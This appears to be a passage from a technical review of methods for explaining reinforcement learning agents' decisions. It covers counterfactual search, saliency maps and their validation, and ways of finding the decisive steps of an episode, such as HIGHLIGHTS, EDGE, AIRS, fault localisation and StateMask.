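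The explanation looks sensible in one example from the large game. The agent had made four guesses, and the last three were enough to narrow the code down to an arrangement of one B and three Cs. Those three had the most influence on its next action, while the first guess and the empty slots had little or none. Beechey and Şimşek also found a variant that is faster to train, which replaces the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state at each update. In the small game, this variant halved the total training time and was more accurate because it avoided the first network's errors.

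The same framework can instead measure influence on the return by estimating what return the agent would get if it lacked certain features at one state. In the coin-flip lamp example, the lamp's influence is 0 at step 1 and 5 at step 2. This measure also requires the rewards and an estimate of what happens after the changed action.

### Finding the nearest change that flips the action

STACHE, the search method by Elashkin and Grumberg, returns actual states rather than scores, which don't show what the agent would have done instead. It requires a deterministic policy and separate state variables, such as a taxi's coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the total difference in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs.

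The search starts from the state to be explained and works outwards one unit of distance at a time, querying the agent at each state. If the action is the same, the state joins what Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region, and the search continues to its neighbours. If the action is different, the state is a counterfactual and the search doesn't continue from it. This can't miss the nearest counterfactual, because every earlier state on a shortest path to it is closer to the start. The action at those states must be unchanged, or one of them would be the nearest counterfactual.

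STACHE was tested on agents at different stages of training in a simple taxi game. In one state, the taxi had reached its passenger and the trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. The region contained only 3 states, which differed only in the destination. So the agent ignored the destination when picking up, as it should, but moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed its action. In another state, the taxi still had to reach the passenger. A half-trained agent drove the wrong way, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained agent drove the right way, and its region contained 125 states.

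The size of the region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task. A small region is right when the agent is picking up a passenger but may be a warning sign when it is driving across open ground. Nor does a small region show that the agent lacks confidence, which is how Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a region of 2 states in a grid navigation game. A deterministic policy has no confidence to measure, and even a good route has places where the agent should turn if it is one cell further along. The search does establish exactly where the action changes.

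The result also depends on how the user divides the state into variables. Raw pixels make poor variables because changing one pixel rarely means anything. The search grows with the size of the region, though one version stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far been limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

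### From a saliency map to a claim about the agent

A saliency map gives scores, but people usually want an explanation, such as "the agent is aiming at the gap in the wall". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test such explanations. They reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers treated a highlighted area as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further or more direct experimental evidence for only 3.

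Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They used versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them edit the game itself, for example by moving a brick or an enemy, and then have it draw a normal screen. For each claim, they made maps with three methods, including blurring.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, and good agents often dig a tunnel through it. The tunnel is bright on the map, but how bright it is depends heavily on its position, so the brightness is not evidence of a general ability to recognise tunnels. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Moving the bricks to the left made the tunnel fainter, and moving them to the right made it brighter. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore its brightness.

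Amidar is a game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character, so the agent may have used the score to guide its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways: occasionally resetting it to zero, setting it to random values, fixing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps. Every change reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, often because the agent died early. But the score's brightness over time was nearly the same as in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27, and was statistically significant for only one change.

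The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were significantly related for only two of the five enemies, and in opposite directions. When Atrey and colleagues deliberately moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant.

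They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but don't explain it. A map can be accurate even when the story drawn from it is wrong. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the displayed score mattered, since the agent did worse when the number changed, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score. In the other two cases the story failed, but blurring a patch may still have changed the output by exactly the amount the map showed. The study shows that a plausible story can be wrong and that a simple edit to the game can reveal this, but it covers only one agent per game, so it doesn't show how often such stories are wrong.

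In Pong, for example, the maps of trained agents correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but people misinterpreted why. The maps in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) highlight the ball and both paddles, which people naturally took to mean that the agent aims the ball past its opponent. The same agent easily beats the opponent in the normal game but cannot return the ball when the opponent is hidden. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that the game moves the opponent's paddle to line up with the ball, so the agent can use the paddle to tell where the ball is.

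*HackAtari* (2024) provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games for tests of this kind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents given a list of the objects on screen instead of pixels coped better with changes to a game's appearance, but still relied on shortcuts that failed when its mechanics changed.

### What to put in place of the missing information

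Blurring a patch produces a screen that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues point out that the policy may not be well defined for such images, because training didn't determine how it should respond to them. A large change in output could mean that the agent used the patch, or that the altered image confused it. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a grey square adds new colours and edges, but the agent may never have seen a blurred patch either. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, found that their agents were sensitive to both blurred and zeroed pixels, and used a constant fill value chosen separately for each game.

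Research on image classifiers suggests that no fill is neutral. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares several common fills, or baselines, and finds that some take images much further from normal ones than others do. A classifier shown only the fill sometimes still assigns a class with high confidence. A generative model can instead paint in a background that keeps the picture realistic, an approach *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses for image classifiers. However, *Back to the Baseline* warns that this makes it hard to separate the painting model's effect from that of the model under study.

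The choice is easier to state exactly when the features are named. Beechey and colleagues describe two common ways to fill in unknown features. One draws them from cases that match the known features, and the other ignores the known features. The two can give different answers even for a simple policy. Suppose the lamp is on half the time and the wall is red exactly when the lamp is on. A ignores the wall and presses only when the lamp is on. When it is on, knowing the whole state raises the probability of pressing from 0.5 to 1.

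| How to fill in unknown features | Credit to lamp | Credit to wall |
|---|---|---|
| From cases that match the known features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Without regard to the known features | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the wall gets half the credit because a red wall reveals that the lamp is on. In the second, the wall correctly gets none, but the calculation includes combinations that never occur, such as a lit lamp and a white wall. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cites an argument from causality theory that removing a feature should break its connection to the others, which supports the second approach. That argument seems right for finding which inputs the policy uses, provided the policy responds sensibly to the impossible combinations.

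FastSVERL uses the first approach, drawing on the states that the agent visits. In the original two-robot task, the lamp is always on, so the average over matching visited states is the same whether or not the lamp is known. The lamp therefore gets a Shapley value of 0. The coin flip gave it 0.25 because it included a state that never occurs in normal operation. An auditor who wants to know what A would do if the lamp failed needs the coin flip, or some other query that includes states the agent doesn't normally visit.

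A third option is to let the change spread to whatever depends on the feature. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that irrigates crops based on humidity, crop weight and sunlight. Humidity also affects crop weight, so changing humidity alone can produce an impossible state. The method changes crop weight to match and measures the combined effect on irrigation. It requires a diagram of which variables affect which, and it estimates what the agent would have done on a more humid day rather than how strongly the agent responds to the humidity reading.

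If a simulator with editable state is available, the simplest solution is often to edit the game instead of the picture, as Atrey and colleagues did. An edit can still change more than intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

### How the methods compare

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five methods on four Atari games. Two are SARFA and the blurring method, and the other three come from image classification. Occlusion sensitivity covers one patch at a time with a solid colour and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers random sets of patches and averages the results. LIME covers random combinations of larger segments and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs.

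One of their checks replaced the agent's learned weights with random ones, a layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that depends on what the agent learned should then change a lot, but the blurring method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all of them, largely fixed the problem, which supports Puri's criticism of the squared difference and is an easy change to make.

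In the other test, Huber and colleagues started with a screen completely obscured by either black or random pixels, then uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, from the most to the least salient pixels. If the map is good, the agent's output for its original action should rise quickly. They measured this output as the Q-value and as the advantage, which leaves out the value of the state. The table shows the average results for Pac-Man, where higher is better. The last row is for random maps.

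| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random pixels | Advantage, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

SARFA did best on the advantage when the test used black and worst when it used random pixels, mainly because SARFA's own maps also used black. When Huber and colleagues remade the maps with blurring, SARFA's advantage score on random pixels rose from −0.74 to 1.12, and its results on black fell to about the level of a random map. The same happened to occlusion sensitivity when they switched it from black to grey. So a map seems to show how the agent responds to one kind of damage to the screen, and may not show how it responds to another. None of the methods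 did well on both kinds, even though Huber and colleagues had tuned them beforehand to do so.

The difference between Q-value and advantage also matters. Every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score displayed on the Pac-Man screen. That score indicates how well the game is going, but that doesn't make it a reason for turning left. Anyone who wants to explain an action should therefore use SARFA or another measure specific to the chosen action, repeat the map with at least two fills, and trust only the regions that stand out with every fill.

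### Learned masks and robot policies

Some newer methods learn which parts of the observation matter instead of testing one patch after another. Zuo and colleagues train a network called VisionMask to produce a mask for each frame. The agent should choose the same action when it sees only the pixels inside the mask, and have no clear preference when it sees only the rest. In Super Mario Bros, the agent kept its original action on 91% of frames masked by VisionMask, compared with 81% for RISE, 79% for LIME and 17% for both SARFA and the blurring method.

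That comparison favours VisionMask, because Zuo and colleagues trained it to keep the original action. They also tested adding or removing the most important pixels first. VisionMask did best in all four games when pixels were added. They report the same for removal, but by their figures SARFA did better in the driving game Enduro. Training VisionMask leaves the agent unchanged, but it requires passing gradients through the agent's network, so someone with only query access couldn't use it.

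For robot policies, Zhang and colleagues use random blur masks, which need no such access. They also measure what share of the most influential area falls on things that should not matter, such as the background or a shadow, and report that this share predicts how well a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions. Someone has to label the irrelevant areas first, and the label can be wrong if, say, a shadow helps the robot judge distance. *VLA-Trace* (2026) instead hides a whole object, the gripper or the background, and measures how much worse the robot performs. It fills the hidden region in several ways, because a plain patch can leave an object's outline visible, and considers both the region and the fill when interpreting each drop in performance.

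## Find the decisive steps from recorded episodes or value estimates

To find the steps that decided an episode's return, someone with a simulator could randomise the agent's action at each step in turn and see how much the return changes, but this can be slow. In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues report that it took almost six days on 500 driving-simulator episodes of about 1,000 steps each. Their method, which fits a model to recorded episodes and uses it to identify the important steps, took 13 minutes.

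Two methods can identify an agent's decisive steps without overriding its actions. If value estimates are available, they show how much the expected return depends on the choice of action in each state. Otherwise, a model fitted to recorded episodes can show which steps best predict the return.

### The gap between good and bad actions

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the difference in value between its best and worst actions:

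I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For example, the decision to take a motorway exit is important because missing it can cause a long delay, while the choice between two equally fast city streets to the destination is unimportant.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average instead. They call a state critical if the difference is above a threshold t that the user chooses:

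max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of actions. The lazy gap comes from 2022 work by Jacq and colleagues on agents that learn when to leave the choice to a default policy. If the default policy acts at random, the lazy gap is also the best value minus the average value.

For A at step 2, pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0, so HIGHLIGHTS gives a score of 10 and the other two give 10 − 5 = 5. At step 1 both actions are worth 10, so every score is 0. The team also loses 5 on average when A acts at random at step 2. This loss always matches the score of the other two methods if the agent takes its best action, because best minus average is then the expected loss from a single random action.

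The choice between worst and average matters more when there are many actions. The table shows three states with ten actions each, for an agent that always takes the best action.

| Values of the ten actions | V | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worth 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine worth 10, one worth 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One worth 10, nine worth 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

HIGHLIGHTS can give the same score to a state where almost any action works and a state where only one does. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of actions. It works reasonably well for finding states where a blunder would do serious damage, but the best action's value minus the average is a better measure for finding states where the result depended on the agent choosing well.

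Amir and Amir's algorithm summarises an agent's behaviour rather than explaining one result. It goes through 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and keeps five clips of 40 steps around the most important states. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, the new state's clip replaces the other's. Since the most important states may all look alike, a second version compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary.

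None of these scores depends on the action the agent took or on how the episode ended. A step where the agent narrowly avoided disaster and a step where it made a fatal mistake can therefore get the same score. To explain a particular loss, it would make sense to check which action the agent took at each high-scoring step.

### Getting the gaps without the agent's Q-values

Huang and colleagues say their approach works for black-box policies because it needs only the output of the policy or of the Q function. But an outsider would usually have to estimate Q again. In a 200-step game of Pong with six actions, trying each action at each step and playing on 100 times after each one would take 120,000 partial games, and would also require overriding the agent.

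If the developer shares V but not Q, there is a cheaper way. From each state, the questioner tries each action for a single step and adds the reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

This still needs a simulator that can be reset, but only 1,200 single steps for the same game, or a few times that if actions have random outcomes.

Huang and colleagues also propose a version that uses only action probabilities. It marks a state as critical if the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, is low. This assumes that an agent commits to one action when the choice matters and acts more randomly when it doesn't. The method works only if training rewarded the agent for acting randomly where possible, as it did for their agents. Ordinary training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, for which every state looks critical.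 Robot A, for example, has an entropy of 0 at step 1 as well as at step 2. Even with suitably trained agents, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy in ways that have no effect, such as varying an action's value beyond the limit at which the environment caps it.

### Ranking steps by V is a different method

In the supplement to EDGE, Guo and colleagues test a simpler method that ranks steps by V(s) and treats the highest as the most important. The ranking did not faithfully reflect which steps decided the game. They explain that training leaves errors in the value estimates, and that V(s) measures the expected return from a state rather than the state's contribution to the result. In Pong, for example, V(s) should be high once the ball has passed the opponent, but by then nothing the agent does matters. In the two-robot task, V(s) can't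 rank the steps at all.

Later papers sometimes include a baseline called "Value-max" and describe it as V(s). That description matches the ranking Guo and colleagues tested, but not HIGHLIGHTS or critical states. Both of those use differences between actions, and Huang and colleagues use V only to estimate Q. A poor result for Value-max is therefore not evidence against either method. Guo and colleagues left the use of Q for future work.

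Yu and colleagues compared AIRS with HIGHLIGHTS and critical states. They randomised the agent's actions at the steps each method chose, and divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising actions at randomly chosen steps. In a task where the agent attacks a simulated computer network with a random layout, HIGHLIGHTS scored 1.03 and critical states 0.98, so neither was much better than picking steps at random. But AIRS itself scored only 1.07, which suggests that this task doesn't separate the methods well.

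AIRS scored highest in all five of Yu and colleagues' tasks. However, they describe both older methods as using the value function to assess states, and do not mention gaps between actions. They trained their driving agent with PPO, which learns V rather than Q, and the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions. Computing a gap for it would require estimating Q and dividing the range into separate actions, and the paper does not explain how they did this.

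### How EDGE reads importance from recorded episodes

EDGE first joins the state and action at each step and passes them through a recurrent network, which produces a vector hₜ summarising the episode up to that step. A small second network turns the last vector into a summary e of the whole episode.

A Gaussian process then turns each step into a single number, fₜ. A Gaussian process is a model of an unknown function that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. How similar depends on a kernel k, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. EDGE adds together one process for steps and one for episodes, so the covariance between step t of episode i and step u of episode j is

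α² k(hₜ of i, hᵤ of j) + β² k′(e of i, e of j)

The first term links similar steps, whether or not they are in the same episode. The second links all the steps of similar episodes. Training sets the weights α and β. Guo and colleagues argue that other methods miss the second kind of link because they process each episode separately.

The last layer predicts the return y as a weighted sum:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

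For games that end in a win or a loss, EDGE uses similar sums to compute the probability of each outcome. The weights are the explanation, so a step with a large weight counts as important. Comparing the weights is reasonable because the Gaussian process prior gives every fₜ the same variance. A penalty on weight size pushes many weights towards zero, which makes the explanation easier to read.

An exact Gaussian process would be far too slow because it compares every step with every other. One training set has 31,900 episodes of 200 steps, or about 6.4 million steps, which would mean about 40 trillion pairs. EDGE instead summarises the steps with 600 representative points that it learns during training.

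The weights are the same for every episode, so each one measures the importance of a step number. That makes sense if the agent's games all unfold similarly, but not if the decisive moment comes at step 40 in one game and step 140 in another. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues start with the steps that matter overall and add any steps in that episode highly correlated with them. They also tried computing separate weights for each episode, but this was slightly less faithful and less stable.

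### EDGE compared with other return models

The three main test games were Pong and two simulated contests between humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper. Guo and colleagues trained EDGE to predict whether the agent won, using 21,500 to 31,900 episodes per game, each padded to 200 steps.

They compared it with four alternatives that use the same records:

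- RUDDER, which takes the change in the predicted return at each step.
- A recurrent network explained by gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each step. They tried six versions and used the most faithful.
- A recurrent network with attention, which gives each step a weight before making the prediction.
- Rationale Net, which learns to select the steps it uses for the prediction.

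EDGE was the most faithful in all three games, on a test that replaces the agent's actions at the chosen steps and measures how much the result changes. Better prediction doesn't explain EDGE's advantage. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE and the three alternatives that predicted wins and losses were all correct on 99.1% to 99.3% of the test episodes but chose different steps, so a model can predict the result very well and still be poor at identifying the steps that decided it.

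Guo and colleagues also tested whether the same steps mattered in new games. They took the 30 steps that each method most often marked as critical across 2,000 wins, then made the agent act at random at those steps in 500 new games. The table shows how far its win rate fell, in percentage points.

| Method | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | 65.5 | 35.1 | 43.5 |
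| Attention | 25.3 | 33.9 | 41.2 |
| Gradients | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.9 |
| Rationale Net | 29.2 | 30.0 | 7.1 |
| RUDDER | 19.9 | 32.5 | 21.8 |

With only 10 steps instead of 30, EDGE still lowered the win rate in Pong by 61.9 points, while the next best method lowered it by 13.2. In the other two games, EDGE's lead over attention was small and not statistically significant over three runs. There was no comparison with 30 randomly chosen steps, so the table doesn't show how much of each fall in win rate was due to choosing the right steps.

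Training is slow, though not much slower than for the alternatives. Guo and colleagues made 100 passes through the Pong data at over seven minutes each, which took about 12 hours in total. After that, producing an explanation takes a fraction of a second.

### Single episodes, long episodes and video

Yu and colleagues object that EDGE's explanations are too general for debugging, because the steps that matter overall may not show why a particular run failed. AIRS also starts with a recurrent network, which turns each state into a vector xₜ, but two further networks then process each vector:

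r = θ(x₀)g(x₀) + θ(x₁)g(x₁) + … + b

The function g turns the vector into a single number, and θ gives that number a weight. Since θ depends on the state, each episode gets its own weights, and their absolute values are the importance scores. AIRS also discards the half of the episode least correlated with the return before it picks any steps. In a cryptocurrency-mining task, the faithfulness of every method tested dropped quickly without this filter.

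It is harder to say how badly EDGE does on long episodes, because its published tests go no further than 200 steps. Guo and colleagues expect more complicated games to need a larger model. Yu and colleagues tested a recurrent network with a linear last layer, which is similar to EDGE without the Gaussian process, but they did not test EDGE itself. They suggest that linear and attention models may not work well on long episodes, and that this may explain why AIRS's lead varied so much between tasks.

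The results only partly support a link between episode length and AIRS's lead. AIRS had a large lead in driving, with 1,000 steps, and a small one in cryptocurrency mining, with 15. But its lead was also small when the agent modified malware over 500 steps, and large in a network task with only 100. Length probably matters, especially since recurrent networks have trouble with long sequences, but something else about the tasks must matter too.

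The Deep State Identifier, introduced by Liu, Zhuge and colleagues in 2023, works from video and doesn't need a record of the agent's actions. One network learns to predict an episode's return from its frames. A second network is trained to select as few frames as possible, such that the first network can still predict the return from those frames but not from the rest. This is similar to how VisionMask selects pixels within a single frame. The Deep State Identifier would suit an onlooker who can film an agent and knows its score but has no access to its internal state.

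### What recorded play cannot show

When the returns don't vary, as in the two-robot task, a model can predict them perfectly while giving every step a weight of zero. A low prediction error is therefore not enough to show that the model has found the decisive steps. EDGE predicted returns in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, with an average error of 0.00007. But well-trained CartPole agents often balance the pole for the whole episode, and if the returns hardly vary, they are easy to predict. Checking how much the returns vary before fitting a model can catch this problem.

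Some variation in the recorded episodes may not be enough, because a model can learn an action's effect only if that action varied. Suppose A fails to press in 1% of episodes. About 10 of 1,000 recorded episodes would then return 0, and a model could learn that A's action at step 2 matters. But B still walks every time, so the model couldn't learn that B's action matters, although a random action by B would lower the return just as much.

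Even when both the actions and the returns vary, the model learns which steps correlate with the result, and these need not be the steps that caused it. Suppose a fault sometimes makes A wait at both step 1 and step 2. The return is then 0 whenever A waits at step 1, so step 1 predicts the result just as well as step 2. More recordings of the same kind would not show which step matters, but overriding A at step 1 alone would. EDGE's explanations of single episodes are particularly prone to this problem because they include, by design, steps correlated with the important ones.

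The last steps of an episode often reveal the result, whether or not they decided it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. In a win at You-Shall-Not-Pass, it highlighted the runner escaping the blocker and crossing the finish line. Guo and colleagues take these as signs that EDGE agrees with human judgement, and they may be right. But crossing the line is how the runner wins, so a model could predict the result from that moment alone. In the Pong game, the paddle may have been out of position because of a mistake made well before the ball arrived.

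### How far back the final result can reach

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives a limit on how far back anyone can trace a final result using only final results. The paper studies production lines and language models' chains of reasoning, but the mathematics also applies to recorded episodes that end in success or failure.

Suppose something might have gone differently at step t of an episode with H steps. Δ² measures how different the two possibilities make the state at that step, using a standard measure called the χ²-divergence. At each later step, the two possibilities become harder to tell apart, because different states can lead to the same next state. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, then

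difference in the final result ≤ η^(H − t) × Δ²

The smaller this difference, the more episodes it takes to detect. With n episodes, a step can only be identified if its distance from the end is no more than

H_crit = ln(nΔ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η)

where ε is the acceptable error, meaning the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss. For a rough figure, one can leave out the term with ε.

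The result requires the agent's policy to be fixed and the episodes to be independent. It must also be possible to group the states so that the next group depends only on the current one, and the final success or failure depends only on the last group. The two possibilities must differ only at step t, and η must be below 1 at every step.

Emadi's worked example uses 1,000 episodes and a Δ² of 9, a large difference equivalent to that between one known state and an even spread over ten states. The horizon is about 26 steps with η = 0.7 and about 41 with η = 0.8. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to a smaller difference and to more episodes.

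| Episodes | Δ² | Horizon for η = 0.7 | Horizon for η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 26 steps | 41 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 13 steps | 21 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 45 steps | 72 steps |

With a thousand times more data, the horizon less than doubles. In a simulation of the first row with 40 steps and η = 0.7, a simple classifier was right 89% of the time one step from the end and did no better than chance at about 23 steps from the end. For η = 0.8, it stayed above chance throughout.

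With 1,000 episodes, a difference too small to detect changes the chance of success by at most about 1.6 percentage points. So if the assumptions hold, a step beyond the horizon was not decisive on average, and we lose little by not detecting its effect.

An early step can be decisive when its effect doesn't fade. If an agent picks up a key at step 10 and needs it at step 900, the effect of picking it up persists in full. The switch in the two-robot task also has a lasting effect because it stays pressed. In these cases η is 1 and the formula sets no limit. We can bound η from the recorded episodes by grouping the states and measuring how much the groups overlap in the states they lead to. If every pair of groups overlaps by at least 0.35, for example, η is at most 0.65.

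The limit also applies only to tests that use the final results alone. EDGE and AIRS have access to the intermediate states as well. A method that learned how each state leads to the next could combine this information across episodes, as ordinary value learning does, and might need fewer episodes.

If recorded episodes aren't independent, 1,000 of them may provide far less information than 1,000 independent ones. Emadi shows that if runs from the same starting point have a correlation of 0.2, 500 of them are only as informative as 5 independent runs. A trained agent that starts from a few similar positions could easily produce correlated episodes like these.

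Recording intermediate results helps much more than recording extra episodes, because each step then only needs to be close enough to the next result. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best if information fades at a constant rate. In a 200-step episode with the values in the first row and η = 0.7, seven checks, one every 25 steps, would bring every step within the horizon. In a game like Pong, the score after each point could provide some of these checks without extra work.

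## Find the decisive steps by replacing the agent's actions

Someone with a simulator can override the agent's actions at chosen steps and measure how the return changes, instead of inferring the change from recorded episodes.

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues separate methods that use recorded episodes from methods that interact with the environment. They note that recorded episodes are little help with states that don't appear in them. Overriding the agent's actions produces episodes that include those states, but it can take a lot of simulation. Most of the methods below are designed to get more information from each simulated episode.

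### Override one step and play on

The simplest experiment replaces the agent's action at one step, returns control to the agent and compares the final return with the usual one. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, define the effect of the agent's action a in state s as

C(s, a) = expected return with a − average expected return with a random action

The agent follows its own policy at all the other steps. For A at step 2, the effect is 5, which equals the gap between the best and the average Q-value. The questioner can measure this effect without value estimates.

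To explain one episode, the questioner resets the simulator to each step of the episode in turn and overrides the agent's action there. Overriding every step of a 200-step episode 100 times requires 20,000 continuations. These last 100 steps on average, for a total of about 2 million simulated steps.

Even then, the results are noisy. If the agent wins half its games, 100 overridden games and 100 ordinary ones give the change in win rate only to within about 14 percentage points. Getting within 2 points takes about 4,800 games of each kind for one step, or nearly a million overridden games for all 200 steps.

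Testing many steps also produces false alarms. If none of the 200 steps mattered, about 10 would pass a 5% significance test. Chance has probably inflated the largest measured loss too. Retesting the top few steps on new episodes helps with both problems. If the simulator allows it, using the same random seed for the ordinary and overridden games removes some of the noise.

A small loss can mean that the action didn't matter or that the agent recovered from the replacement. A car that drifts out of its lane for one step may steer back at the next. In a team, other members may also compensate. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient over time. The paper divides the total effect of changing one action into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that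 passes through the state of the environment.

Saulières describes methods in which the user chooses the replacement action, instead of having it picked at random, and then compares the rewards of the two sequences. This suits a question like "what if the car had braked here?" Random actions are better for searching through steps when the user doesn't suspect any particular one.

### Replace many actions at once and count the failures

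*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) uses each episode to test many states at once. It borrows spectrum-based fault localisation from software testing, where a programmer records which lines of code each test executes. A line is more suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones.

Replacing an agent's action in a particular state is the equivalent of executing a suspicious line of code. The user first chooses a condition that determines whether an episode passes or fails, such as a minimum reward, and a default action, such as repeating the previous action. The first time an episode reaches a state, the algorithm randomly selects either the agent's action or the default action, and it uses the same selection if the state comes up again in that episode. The chance of replacement was 20% in most of the experiments.

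Suppose the questioner runs the two-robot task 1,000 times, giving each of A's actions a 20% chance of being replaced with a coin flip and leaving B's actions unchanged. The expected counts are as follows.

| | A at step 1 | A at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action replaced, episode failed | 20 | 100 |
| Action replaced, episode passed | 180 | 100 |
| Action kept, episode failed | 80 | 0 |
| Action kept, episode passed | 720 | 800 |
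| Ochiai score | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The Ochiai score is one of four formulas that Pouget and colleagues use:

score = Fᵣ / √[(Fᵣ + Fₖ)(Fᵣ + Pᵣ)]

Fᵣ and Pᵣ are the numbers of failed and passed episodes in which the action was replaced, and Fₖ is the number of failed episodes in which the agent kept its action. The score is high if most failures involve a replacement in that state and most replacements there lead to failure. As printed, the paper's definitions swap the replaced and kept actions, so anyone who implements them as written would rank the most important states last.

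The algorithm scores every state using the same 1,000 episodes. Choosing the replacements at random also removes the link between A's actions at steps 1 and 2 that made the recorded episodes ambiguous.

Pouget and colleagues used 5,000 episodes for CartPole and for MiniGrid, in which an agent finds its way across a grid. For Atari games they used 500 or 1,000 (the paper gives both numbers), and each ranking took 21 to 36 minutes. The method needs the same state to recur many times, so they merged similar Atari screens by shrinking them to 18 × 14 pixels with a few shades of grey.

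To test a ranking, they let the agent choose its own action only in the top-ranked states and used the default action everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy they had to keep to recover 90% of its performance, compared with a random ranking.

| Task | States kept | States kept, random ranking | Steps using the agent's action | Steps, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
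| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The percentage of states and the percentage of steps can be very different. In Space Invaders, the agent needed its own actions in only 30% of states, but it was in one of those states at 93% of steps, so the default action was used at only 7% of steps. The table also somewhat favours fault localisation because it uses the best of the four formulas at each point.

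In 6 of the 23 Atari games, restoring the agent's actions never recovered 90% of its performance, however many were restored. This was mainly because the agent kept reaching states that had no score in the ranking, where it had to use the default action. In Boxing, these made up 75% of the states it visited. Merging more states or running more episodes would help.

The ranking also depends on the default action. Pouget and colleagues report that random actions gave similar or slightly worse results than repeating the previous action, but the difference was sometimes large. In Pong, the share of steps that needed the agent's own action rose from 42% to 96% with random actions. A state is therefore important when the agent's action is much better than a particular alternative. Pouget and colleagues suggest choosing the alternative and the passing condition to fit the question. For instance,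 a study of what makes a car crash could use whether it crashed as the condition and continuing straight ahead as the default.

McNamee and Chockler compared fault localisation with their direct measure in 20 MiniGrid environments where the agent had to avoid lava. The two methods did about equally well. They prefer the direct measure because it is easier to interpret, which seems fair. But fault localisation is the better choice when simulation takes a lot of compute.

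### StateMask: train a network to choose the replacements

Counting works only when states recur. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a neural network, which can generalise from one state to similar ones. This mask network is a second policy, trained to replace as many of the agent's actions as it can without changing the return.

At each step, the mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's action is used. If it outputs 1, a random action replaces it. The importance of a step is the probability that the mask network outputs 0. The agent never changes and is part of the mask network's environment.

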